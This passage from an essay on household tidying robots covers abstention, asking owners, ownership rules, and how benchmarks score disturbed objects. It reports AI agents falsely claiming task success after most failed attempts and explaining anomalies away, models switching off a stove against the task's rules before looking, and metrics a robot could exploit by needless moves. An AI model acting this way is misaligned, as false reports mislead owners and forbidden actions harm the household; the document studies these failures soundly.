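APOLLO scores 0.77 for the Exclusionist, by far its best result, but a robot that did nothing would score about 0.72. Across all ten profiles, APOLLO's lead over doing nothing is about 0.09, and more than a quarter of that lead comes from Cluttercore, for whom abstaining is almost never right. The language model alone scores lower than doing nothing, both on average and for half of the profiles.

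The embedding model's 0.56 at abstaining is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model abstained when it shouldn't have. A robot that left a random 56% of all objects unplaced would also score about 0.56. The published scores don't separate objects that a system put on the wrong surface from objects that it wrongly left unplaced. The embedding model made one of these two errors on 83% of the objects that belonged on a surface.

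The model may have abstained too readily. Suppose a user leaves 30% of objects unplaced and spreads the other 70% evenly over 14 surfaces. Each surface then has a 5% share, so a model with no information about an object would do best to predict "unplaced". This model must often have had very little information, because five arrangements of up to 20 objects can cover at most 100 of the 581 in the catalog, and unlike a language model it has no general knowledge about the rest. For an unfamiliar object, the bonus $b_s$ could easily determine the prediction, and "unplaced" would tend to have a large one. Some of the 0.56 therefore probably comes from leaving unfamiliar objects unplaced, which is cautious but has little to do with the user's taste.

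The researchers partly chose the share of objects to leave out. Gemma left so many objects unplaced that they kept only a random 40% of those. If they had kept them all, a robot that always abstained would have scored about 0.48 on average instead of 0.30, assuming they thinned out every profile evenly. The other systems' scores would have changed too, so it's impossible to say how far ahead APOLLO would have been. The preferences come from a role-playing language model, and nobody checked them against real people. Collin and Ayub acknowledge both limits and describe their results as proof of concept.

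### Leaving an object unplaced and leaving it undisturbed

APOR tests one kind of restraint. The robot decides only about objects that are waiting for a place, and everything already in the room stays where it is, so even a bad decision can't disturb it. In the invented living room, the jigsaw, the vase and the reading glasses would all stay put. The robot would have to decide about the jigsaw only if somebody had already taken it off the table, and by then abstaining would be too late to keep it undisturbed.

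The two decisions also differ in what happens to the object. A robot that abstains from unpacking a box leaves the frying pan in the box, where it does no harm and somebody will find it. In a lived-in room, an object the robot doesn't move stays on the table or the floor, and whether it should be there depends on who put it down and why.

A robot could use a placement system to check objects that are already in place, by predicting where each one would go if it weren't already placed and moving it if the prediction differed from its current location. But this would also move objects whose current places are acceptable but not the best. APOLLO agreed with people's own choices 61% of the time on PARSEC, so a robot that followed its predictions would move roughly 39% of the objects that people had placed correctly, or about two of the six correctly placed objects in the living room.

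### Why placement examples are not enough

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about where everything in a living room goes. Both keep novels on the bookshelf, shoes on the rack and jigsaws in the games cupboard. But Ana wants her robot to clear the table every evening, whatever is on it, while Ben wants his to leave anything he hasn't finished. If they each give the robot examples of where things go, their examples will be identical. A robot that learns only from those examples will treat both homes the same way, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

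More examples would not help. Let $D$ be the examples, $d$ the destinations that Ana and Ben share, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their different rules about what the robot may move. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the robot is in Ana's home rather than Ben's:

$$
\frac{P(a_1 \mid D, d)}{P(a_2 \mid D, d)} = \frac{P(D \mid d, a_1)}{P(D \mid d, a_2)} \times \frac{P(a_1 \mid d)}{P(a_2 \mid d)}
$$

If the examples only record destinations, Ana and Ben are equally likely to give them, so the middle fraction is 1 and the robot's odds don't change, however many examples it receives. A better language model might start with more sensible odds, because it can predict that most people don't want an unfinished jigsaw boxed up, but it would make the same guess for Ana and Ben.

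The argument applies to examples that show where an object goes, which is the kind TidyBot uses. It doesn't apply to the objects people leave alone when they tidy, which are evidence about their rules. APOR's past arrangements include what the user left out, so they contain similar evidence for objects that are waiting for a place, and APOLLO could learn from it when to abstain.

### Asking the owner

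A robot can also ask the user questions. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) chooses the most useful ones for a robot that puts groceries into a fridge. The robot watches two demonstrations, and GPT-4 writes several rules that fit both. If the rules lead to different plans for the new groceries, the robot asks yes-or-no questions until one plan is good enough under all the rules that are still plausible.

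It picks the question $q$ that should reduce its uncertainty most:

$$
q^* = \underset{q}{\arg\max}\; H[P(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H[P(\theta \mid q, o)]\big]
$$

where $\theta$ is the owner's rule, $o$ is the answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The fridge robot asks only about where food goes, but the same method would work for the jigsaw on the rug. Five rules fitted the owner's example: leave the half-finished jigsaw, leave jigsaws, leave toys and games, leave anything unfinished, and leave projects somebody is still working on. If all five are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Asking whether to put away a boxed jigsaw splits the rules three to two and removes 0.97 bits on average. Asking about a half-eaten sandwich separates only "leave anything unfinished" from the other four and removes 0.72, so the robot should start with the boxed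 jigsaw. If the owner says to put away the boxed jigsaw, leave a half-built Lego castle, and clear away the sandwich, only the rule about current projects is left.

Wang and colleagues tested their system on 100 fridge scenarios, with a language model playing the owner.

| Method | Correct preference (%) | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the demonstrations, as TidyBot does | 35 | 0 |
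| Language model runs the whole conversation | 39 | About 7.7 |
| Language model chooses among the same candidate rules | 43 | 4 |
| APRICOT | 58 | 2.15 |

Questions clearly helped, and choosing them well helped more than asking many. For the more complex preferences, extra questions lowered accuracy because each one gave the language models another chance to make a mistake. In nine of APRICOT's 42 failures, the simulated owner gave a wrong answer, which a real owner might not have done.

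In another 11 failures, the true preference was not among the candidates. This is a more serious problem when the owner wants things left alone. If no candidate rule is to leave things alone, the robot's questions cannot reveal that preference, and the robot will still settle on one of the candidates. The method also needed about 140 language model calls, which took nearly ten minutes, before the robot could ask its first question. After that, the questions came almost instantly.

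*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) looked at how questions burden the person who answers them. The system works through smart glasses, so the robot shares the wearer's view. When the wearer handles an object, a language model lists personal facts that would change what the robot should do in household tasks that might involve the object. For a mug, these could include who owns it, what they drink from it, and whether other people may use it. The system drops facts it already has and scores each remaining one from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing, and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot. It multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result.

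In the experiment, 18 people each tidied three sets of five objects in a simulated home. With one set, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. With the other two, the robot asked up to three questions per object, either afterward or while they worked. They then rated several kinds of burden from 1 to 7.

| Burden | Person decides what to teach | Questions afterward | Questions during the task |
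|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what information the robot lacked. One participant realized that an object's use and usual location were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". That matters when deciding what not to put away, because few people would think to tell a robot about every object it should leave alone. Asking during the task seemed to interrupt people more, though the evidence was weak, and 11 of the 18 participants still liked it best. Total workload hardly changed.

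Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot learned the right facts. One participant complained that the robot said it had remembered his answer but not what it had remembered, so he couldn't have caught an error. The robot would also ask too many questions outside the laboratory. At three per object, it would ask up to 900 in a home with 300 movable objects. Asking about general rules, as APRICOT does, would cover more objects with each answer.

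Asking once isn't enough if people's preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared asking questions before an action with receiving corrections after it. A simulated robot chose or placed items for 40 users played by language models, and the users' preferences changed halfway through. The table gives the share of tasks the robot got right after it had a chance to learn.

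| What the robot learned from | Original preferences (%) | Changed preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 |

After preferences changed, the robot that relied on questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes seemed to answer every request, so it stopped asking. Corrections fixed this, but only after the robot had acted on an outdated note. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that a robot needs some feedback of this kind to keep up with changing preferences, and that it can make only about one mistake per change.

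Bringing the wrong drink does little harm, but if a robot boxes up a jigsaw, correcting it afterwards doesn't undo the damage. It would therefore make sense for a robot to recheck even a note it is confident about before doing anything it can't undo, although it would then ask some questions it already has answers to.

### Learning rules about what belongs to whom

A robot can learn some rules about what to leave alone without asking questions, because people often object when somebody touches their belongings. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns from such objections. In their example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this, the robot can learn that it shouldn't pick up the mug because it belongs to Casey.

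The system keeps three kinds of record: a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules such as `forbid trash if ownedBy any`. Each rule applies to a specific action, so the robot may learn that it can move a receipt but must not throw it away, a distinction it couldn't make with a single "leave it" option.

The robot can also reason from a prohibition back to an owner:

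$$
P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\, P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}
$$

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a wallet belongs to somebody, and its only rule is not to throw away owned things. If a person stops it from throwing the wallet away, the probability of ownership rises to 1. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, and it is 50% sure that the wallet is red, the prohibition has two possible explanations, so the probability of ownership rises only to $0.30 / 0.65 \approx 0.46$.

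Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks, 15 of which belonged to one of three people. The robot had to collect or throw away every block it was allowed to, and received a correction whenever it wrongly acted or wrongly held back. It made about 6.3 mistakes in each task, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing things away. The system learned quickly, but it needed several mistakes to do so because it treats any action as allowed until a rule forbids it. That default is risky when a robot handles personal belongings such as photographs.

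The identification problem also arises here, because many rules can fit a few examples. When the system knew the permissions for all the objects and was certain who owned them, its rules predicted permissions with 99.5% accuracy. With a quarter of the permissions, accuracy fell to 78.7%, and the rules often differed in meaning from the true ones. The problem is milder than with a list of destinations, because these examples give evidence about what the robot may touch, so more of them help. A person can also state the rule outright.

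Later systems have focused on identifying an object's owner. The robot in *Whose Is This?* tries to distinguish the owner from someone who is only using the object, such as a child who has borrowed a parent's computer. It gives a language model each person's role in the family and a summary of who has used the object, and asks the family when more than one owner seems plausible or its confidence is low. In a simulated home with three people and 34 objects, it identified the exact set of owners 98.8% of the time, but it had to ask many questions. In the example run, its estimates settled only around the twentieth round of questions, and it still listed the son's cup as his mother's.

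The robot in *COOL* infers who owns an object from its record of who has handled it, without asking anyone. In a test based on one invented day in an office, it answered all the ownership questions correctly, compared with 33% without that record. A language model wrote the log of that day, so the clues were probably clearer than in a real office. The robot uses what it infers to find people's things for them, but it has no rules about what it may do with those things.

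Knowing who owns each object would settle few of a robot's decisions in a living room, because almost everything in a home belongs to somebody and a robot that never picked up owned things would never tidy. Casey may be glad to have a mug washed but furious to find the desk rearranged. The rules that Tan and colleagues use can include an object's location, so they could protect Casey's things on Casey's desk. The rules have no condition for unfinished work and cannot be set to expire, but the family could still forbid the robot to touch a particular unfinished jigsaw.

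## How scores and benchmarks treat objects that should have stayed put

Many tests of household robots don't penalize a robot for disturbing objects it should have left alone, because researchers usually score only the objects that the task concerns. A robot could move a family's unfinished jigsaw, even if the family had forbidden it, and lose no points. Some researchers do count the other objects, most simply by cancelling the score of any robot that disturbs them.

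### The "do no harm" test

Batra and colleagues proposed scoring rearrangement by completion, the percentage of goal tests the robot passes on the objects its task concerns. Each test is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the book is on the table. They preferred this to averaging each object's distance from its target, because one object left far away could ruin the average for an otherwise good result.

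They are much less forgiving about everything else in the room. They argue that a robot hasn't succeeded if it gets the target objects right but breaks something or makes a mess elsewhere, because a useful robot has to understand which things it should interact with. It must therefore also pass a "do no harm" test to score above zero. The score is $c \times h$, where $c$ is completion and $h$ is 1 if the robot passes the test and 0 if it fails.

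A benchmark's designer decides what counts as harm. The simplest test checks that every object outside the task is still where it started, for example by requiring enough overlap between its initial and final positions. A designer can relax this for objects that nobody minds the robot moving, or add a limit on the force applied to an object. A robot that picks up a vase, carries it around the room and puts it back passes the simplest test, and a robot that sets the vase down hard enough to crack it may pass too. A force limit could detect the hard landing.

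The test also requires a list of the objects outside the task. This list is easy to write when the instruction is to put a plate on the table. In tidying, most of the problem is working out which objects the task concerns, so the designer must already have decided whether each object in the room should move. RoomR has such a list because its software made the mess, but nobody has one for a real home.

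### Scores for the invented living room

In the invented living room, the robot put away three of the four misplaced objects, missed the shoe, and boxed up the jigsaw. The table compares this robot with one that puts away the same three objects but leaves the jigsaw alone, one that does nothing, and one that only boxes up the jigsaw. It lists completion, RoomR's %FixedStrict (written as a fraction), Housekeep's object success, and the net success rate that Han and colleagues used in Housekeep's scenes. Object success and the net rate each have two rows because they depend on whether the benchmark accepts the jigsaw's new place.

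| Score | Three repairs, jigsaw boxed | Three repairs, jigsaw left | Nothing moved | Only the jigsaw boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Completion with the "do no harm" test | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| %FixedStrict | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Object success, new place wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Object success, new place acceptable | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Net success rate, new place wrong | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
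| Net success rate, new place acceptable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The oddest result is in the fifth row. Object success also counts correct objects that the robot picked up, so boxing the jigsaw raises the number of scored objects from four to five. If the games cupboard is an acceptable place for it, the number of successes also rises, from three to four, so the robot scores 0.80 instead of 0.75. If it also moved the other five correct objects to acceptable places, it would score 0.90. In general, if a robot has placed $k$ out of $n$ misplaced objects correctly, moving $m$ correct objects between acceptable places changes its score from

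$$
\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{k+m}{n+m}
$$

which is higher whenever $k < n$. Kant and colleagues do report an efficiency score that would reveal the needless move. The robot handled four objects and only three needed moving, so its efficiency is at most 0.75, compared with 1.00 if it had left the jigsaw alone.

All of this assumes that the benchmark counts the table as a correct place for the jigsaw. If most survey participants said that jigsaws belong in a cupboard, Housekeep would count the jigsaw as a fifth misplaced object and boxing it up as a fourth repair, and even the efficiency score could be perfect.

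The "do no harm" test and %FixedStrict have a different weakness in that they never score a harmful robot below one that does nothing. A robot that only boxes up the jigsaw scores 0 on both, and so does a robot that never moves. Causing harm cancels any credit the robot has earned, so disturbing five objects scores no worse than disturbing one. Of the scores in the table, only the net success rate can fall below zero.

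### What a robot has to lose

This would affect a robot that tried to maximize its %FixedStrict. Suppose it has repaired $k$ of the four misplaced objects and disturbed nothing. It is considering one last object, which it believes is misplaced with probability $q$, and it knows where the object would go. If it stops, it scores $k/4$. If it moves the object, it scores $(k+1)/4$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. On average, moving the object is better when

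$$
q \cdot \frac{k+1}{4} > \frac{k}{4}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{k}{k+1}.
$$

After one repair, the robot should be more than 50% sure before it moves anything else, and after three repairs, more than 75% sure. With no repairs, it has no score to lose, so it would gain on average by moving an object that it was almost certain should stay put. It also has no reason to be careful once it has broken something it can't restore.

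The net success rate counts a repair and a disturbance equally, so the threshold stays at 50% if a disturbed object ends up somewhere wrong. Neither rule depends on what the object is. If an owner would mind losing the jigsaw as much as finding twenty shoes on the floor, the robot should be more than $20/21$, or about 95%, sure that the jigsaw is misplaced before moving it. A benchmark could give each object its own penalty, but somebody would have to choose the penalties.

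### How small error rates add up

A rule that cancels the whole score for one disturbance also makes small error rates expensive. If a room has $n$ correctly placed objects and the robot disturbs each with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them survive with probability $(1-p)^n$. With the living room's six correctly placed objects and the 5% error rate assumed earlier,

$$
0.95^6 \approx 0.74.
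$$

A robot that repaired all four misplaced objects on every visit would therefore average about 74% on %FixedStrict, even though its plain completion rate would be 100%. If it tidied every evening, it would have a 12% chance of going a week without disturbing an object that should have stayed put.

To leave all six objects alone on 95% of visits, the robot would need an error rate below 0.85% per object. In a house with 290 correctly placed objects, the rate would have to be below 0.018%, or about one mistake per 5,700 objects. A laboratory test with a few dozen objects can't establish that a robot is that reliable.

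Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over the objects. A robot that can't recognize an unfinished jigsaw may take it apart every evening and never touch the other five objects. Its average error rate would be one in six. At that rate, the formula predicts that about a third of visits would be free of damage, but none would be.

### BEHAVIOR's disarrangement measures

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, measured disturbance separately from success. Their benchmark consists of 100 simulated household activities. The main score, $Q$, is the fraction of the goal's conditions that hold:

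$$
Q = \max_i \frac{\text{number of true conditions in } C_i}{\text{number of conditions in } C_i}
$$

Each $C_i$ is a set of conditions that would complete the activity, and $Q$ uses the set the robot has come closest to satisfying.

Two of the secondary measures concern how much the robot changes the scene. *Kinematic disarrangement* measures how far it moves things. *Logical disarrangement* measures changes in the states and relationships that the benchmark tracks, such as which object is on top of which. Sliding a vase along a sideboard adds to the kinematic measure but probably not to the logical one. Researchers can compare only the initial and final scenes, or they can add up every change along the way. The second method also counts picking up the vase and putting it back.

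Srivastava and colleagues class these two measures of disarrangement as efficiency measures, along with time and distance traveled. They argue that a successful solution may be ineffective if it takes too long or disrupts the scene. Neither disarrangement measure separates wanted changes from unwanted ones, so putting a shoe on the rack counts as disarrangement, just as boxing up a jigsaw does. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations by people in virtual reality as a baseline, and they suggest expressing a robot's disarrangement relative to a person's.

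A baseline doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose moving an object to a new receptacle counts as one logical change. A person who correctly tidied the invented living room would make four changes, one for each misplaced object. The robot that moved three of them correctly and boxed up the jigsaw would also make four, so its logical disarrangement would match the person's. To reveal the mistake, the measure would have to cover only objects that didn't need to move for the activity.

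The competition based on BEHAVIOR appears to have dropped both measures. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge listed simulated time, distance traveled and hand movement as its secondary measures, and *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's account, lists the same three. According to a rule clarification for the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025), $Q$ alone determined the ranking, and the secondary measures only broke ties. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 tasks and again ranks entries by average task success with partial credit. Its overview mentions no measure of disturbance. Under the 2025 rules, a robot that carried the jigsaw to a cupboard could lose a tie because of the extra time and movement, but so could a robot that made an unnecessary trip of the same length without moving any objects.

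### Checklists and wasted actions

Other recent benchmarks also focus on the objects named in the task. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) counts a task as successful when every object on a checklist has the right state and position, so an object that isn't on the list can't lower the score.

Adding the correctly placed objects to the list rewards a robot for doing nothing. If the goal for the living room listed all ten objects as ordinary conditions, a robot that never moved would score 60%. The robot that boxed up the jigsaw would score 80%, and one that made the same repairs without touching the jigsaw would score 90%. *PAIR* (2026), a test of household robots in homes with networked devices, avoids giving credit for inaction by not counting subtask conditions that already hold when the robot receives its instruction, with one exception for a robot that starts within range of the first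 place it has to go. But "the vase is on the sideboard" already holds at the start, so a rule like this also rules out credit for leaving the vase alone. The "do no harm" test avoids both problems because it can only take credit away.

A penalty for wasted actions is another possible safeguard. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) scores seven household tasks, including preparing a table for guests and cleaning up, and weights completion by how many skill attempts the robot needed compared with a person. It adapts a navigation measure, success weighted by path length, which multiplies success by

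$$
\frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}
$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the reference path and $p$ is the length of the robot's. If we apply the same formula to skill attempts in the living room, a person needs eight, a pickup and a placement for each of the four misplaced objects. The robot used six on its three repairs and two on the jigsaw, which also makes eight. It therefore gets no penalty, because skipping the shoe saved exactly as many attempts as it wasted on the jigsaw. Even when a needless move does cost something, the cost is the same for a cushion as for a jigsaw.

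*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a success-or-failure score based only on the state a robot achieves can hide wrong placements, repeated attempts and excessive force. In a home, any of these could involve objects that should have stayed put.

### RobotAgentBench's tidying task

In the room-tidying scenario of RobotAgentBench (Mao et al., October 2026), the robot is supposed to leave alone any object that is already where the household keeps it.

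The scoring rules describe no deduction for disturbing an object that was correctly placed from the start. Each job has its own points, which the robot starts to earn when it touches the relevant object, and its final score is its share of all the available points. The robot can lose points if it knocks over something it has already put away, because the software keeps checking completed placements. But a robot that finished every job and then knocked a correctly placed vase off the sideboard could apparently still get full marks.

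Some of the shorter tasks protect particular things. For example, when the robot has to clear objects from a tablecloth, the task is complete only if the cloth is still in place. The designers wrote that requirement into the task, and they would have to add one for anything else they wanted to protect.

The table gives the average tidying score over 30 versions of the scenario. Codex (GPT-6 Astra), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) and Antigravity CLI (Gemini 4 Argon) are coding agents that control the robot by writing programs. The bottom two systems are learned control policies working alone.

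| System | Tidying progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Codex, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 20.7 |
| Codex with a learned control policy | 17.6 |
| Codex | 17.4 |
| Claude Code | 9.5 |
| Antigravity CLI | 6.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 1.6 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 0.7 |

The best score includes points for partial work, so it doesn't mean that the robot put away a fifth of the objects. Across the benchmark's four open-ended scenarios, that system started only 20.3% of its assigned jobs. A robot that handles so few objects has little opportunity to disturb the others, so its low score isn't evidence that it was careless or restrained. As agents improve, they will handle more objects, and the lack of a deduction for disturbing objects that should have stayed put will matter more.

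### Putting things back

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots notice and repair their own mistakes. The benchmark has 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, each in three versions. Every task contains a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail. A language model controls the arm using simple commands and camera images, and it isn't told whether it succeeded until it declares the task finished or runs out of its budget.

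Ten of the tasks require the robot to deal with a disturbed scene. In four of these, the instructions protect something that was already in place.

| Job | What has to end up as it was | The trap |
|---|---|---|
| Put the butter in a basket | The angle of the turntable under the butter | The robot has to turn the turntable to reach the butter |
| Move the ketchup from a tray to a basket | Everything else on the tray | Lifting the ketchup knocks a box off |
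| Put the ketchup in a basket | The position and orientation of every other item | Lifting the ketchup shifts a box |
| Put three cubes in a box | A tall glass bottle, which must stay upright | An arm that moves too low hits the bottle |

In the turntable task, the robot cannot avoid disturbing things, so it can succeed only by putting them back. The correct angle appears only in the images from the start of the task, so the robot has to consult those images or remember what they showed. This resembles RoomR, except that the robot causes the disturbance itself.

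Most of LEAF's tasks reset to the original scene after a failed attempt. But in six of the ten disturbed-scene tasks, including both ketchup tasks and the turntable, the scene stays as the robot left it. A reset would repair the scene for the robot, and in a home someone would have to do that by hand.

Averaged over all ten tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol each succeeded on the first attempt in 70.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 66.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol never succeeded. These averages don't show how often a model kept the bottle standing or restored the turntable, because three of the other tasks involve an interruption, such as an item slipping from the gripper, and three involve the robot upsetting its own earlier work.

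A successful run could also involve a good deal of disturbance. Across all 40 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt in 50.0% of runs, but it finished without an error in only 6.7%. In the other 43.3%, it made a mistake and then repaired it. A score based on the final state would treat both kinds of run alike. The difference hardly matters for a box that goes back on a tray, but a robot that knocks over a glass bottle may not be able to repair its mistake.

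Agents were much worse at restoring steps they had completed and then accidentally undone, such as knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. Xie and colleagues tracked this in 13 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 undid an earlier step in 36% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in about half of theirs. The agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of those attempts. In the logs, once an agent had marked a step as done, it kept working on the remaining objects and seldom checked that step again.

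An owner couldn't always rely on the robot to report the problem either. In two tasks with hard-to-see failures, agents wrongly claimed success after 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Agents inspected the scene after releasing the last object in only 14% of the false claims. These tasks involved a transparent lid and a box that was too short, not objects that should have stayed put, but a robot that doesn't check the scene after its last movement could also miss a fallen bottle.

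Xie and colleagues wrote a short set of working rules, LEAF-Lite, and adding it to GPT-6.1-Sol's prompt improved the agent's performance. The rules require the agent to recheck all completed steps after finishing each new one, and to restore anything it has undone before moving on.

| Measure | Without the rules (%) | With LEAF-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration of undone steps | 25 | 60 |
| False claims of completion | 22 | 14 |
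| Success on the first attempt | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Success within three attempts | 75.0 | 90.0 |

Since the model and its controls stayed the same, part of the earlier failure must have come from not checking, rather than from an inability to make the repair. But the rules cover only steps the robot has completed, so they don't protect a vase that stood on the sideboard all along. To protect it in the same way, a tidying robot would have to record the whole room before it started and compare the room with that record as it worked. It would then face the same problem as RoomR's systems, which detected changes that hadn't happened.

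### Wrong choices and clumsy movements

A final-state score such as %FixedStrict is 0 whether a robot knocks over a vase because it decided to move the vase or because its arm hit it on the way to something else. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the robot needs a better rule about what to leave alone or better control of its arm.

LEAF mostly shows whether a robot disturbs objects by accident and whether it fixes what it disturbed. Its instructions state what has to stay in place, so the robot doesn't have to work out that the bottle matters. A robot could score perfectly on all ten disturbed-scene tasks and still box up a jigsaw that nobody had told it to leave alone.

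In RobotAgentBench, an agent can fail by choosing the wrong object or by moving badly, but most of the benchmark's evidence is about movement. When Mao and colleagues analyzed the coding agents' execution problems, 82.1% were movements that were infeasible or fell short, and 15.3% were errors in code or in using the controls. These percentages cover only problems in carrying out actions, so they don't show how often an agent successfully moved an object that should have stayed put.

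One part of the benchmark tests more directly whether the robot chooses the right object. The robot reads a description of what somebody needs, such as rain protection that covers the shoulders, and has to touch the one suitable object. Touching a wrong object ends the episode with no points. Antigravity CLI got 80.0% of these right but scored only 29.2% on physical tasks with explicit instructions. Codex scored 38.3% on choosing objects and 32.4% on the physical tasks. The two kinds of score aren't strictly comparable, because the first requires a single correct touch and the second gives partial credit. Still, they suggest that Antigravity CLI often identified the right object but couldn't complete the physical task. Every episode in the object-choice part contained an object the robot was supposed to touch, so none tested whether it would leave everything alone.

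*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating wrong choices. Its simulator moves the robot along computed paths and omits fine control of its body, so clumsiness has little effect on the results. Most of the 20 tasks involve alarms, visitors and errands, not tidying, but in several the right response is to leave something as it is.

A smoke alarm, for example, may mean that a pan is on fire, in which case the robot should switch off the stove and call emergency services. It may also mean that somebody is cooking, in which case the stove has to stay on. The software checks some conditions at every step of an episode, not only at the end. If $p$ means "the stove is on", the cooking task requires

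$$
G\,p
$$

where $G$ means "at every step". A robot that switched the stove off and then on again would fail, although the final state would look right. A similar condition could protect a jigsaw from a robot that took it apart and put the pieces back on the table.

Including several tasks that start with the same alarm also prevents a robot from scoring well by always responding the same way. For example, a robot fails if it switches off the stove while somebody is cooking or leaves it on during a fire. ElMallah and colleagues report a group score that gives credit only if the robot handles every task with the same alarm correctly. None of the six models they tested earned this credit for smoke or for water leaks. A tidying benchmark could use the same design by showing a robot two identical jigsaws, one that the family adds a few pieces to every evening and one that they have said they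 are giving up on.

Each model attempted every task twice. The table counts the failed episodes in which a model did something the task forbade, and those in which it omitted an intervention the task required. A failed episode can have both problems or neither.

| Model | Failed episodes | Forbidden intervention | Missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
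| Sonnet 5 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna 6 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 12 | 2 |
| All models | 122 | 42 | 16 |

Five of the six models intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene. Many of these errors came from acting without looking at the scene, rather than from misreading it. Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Luna 6 usually switched off the stove or the water within one simulated second of the alarm, and 39 of their 40 such commands came before they had taken a picture. Acting early is easier to justify when a pan may be about to catch fire than when a novel is on the sofa, so these models might well act less hastily when tidying.

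Gemma 4 31B seemed to be the exception, with no forbidden interventions. But it also missed most of the emergency calls it should have made, so it probably avoided some forbidden interventions simply by not acting. When ElMallah and colleagues tested it in ten more simulated homes, however, it made forbidden interventions in 15 of 174 episodes. It switched off the stove while somebody was cooking in seven of the eight homes where they ran that task, although it had left the stove alone both times in the original house.
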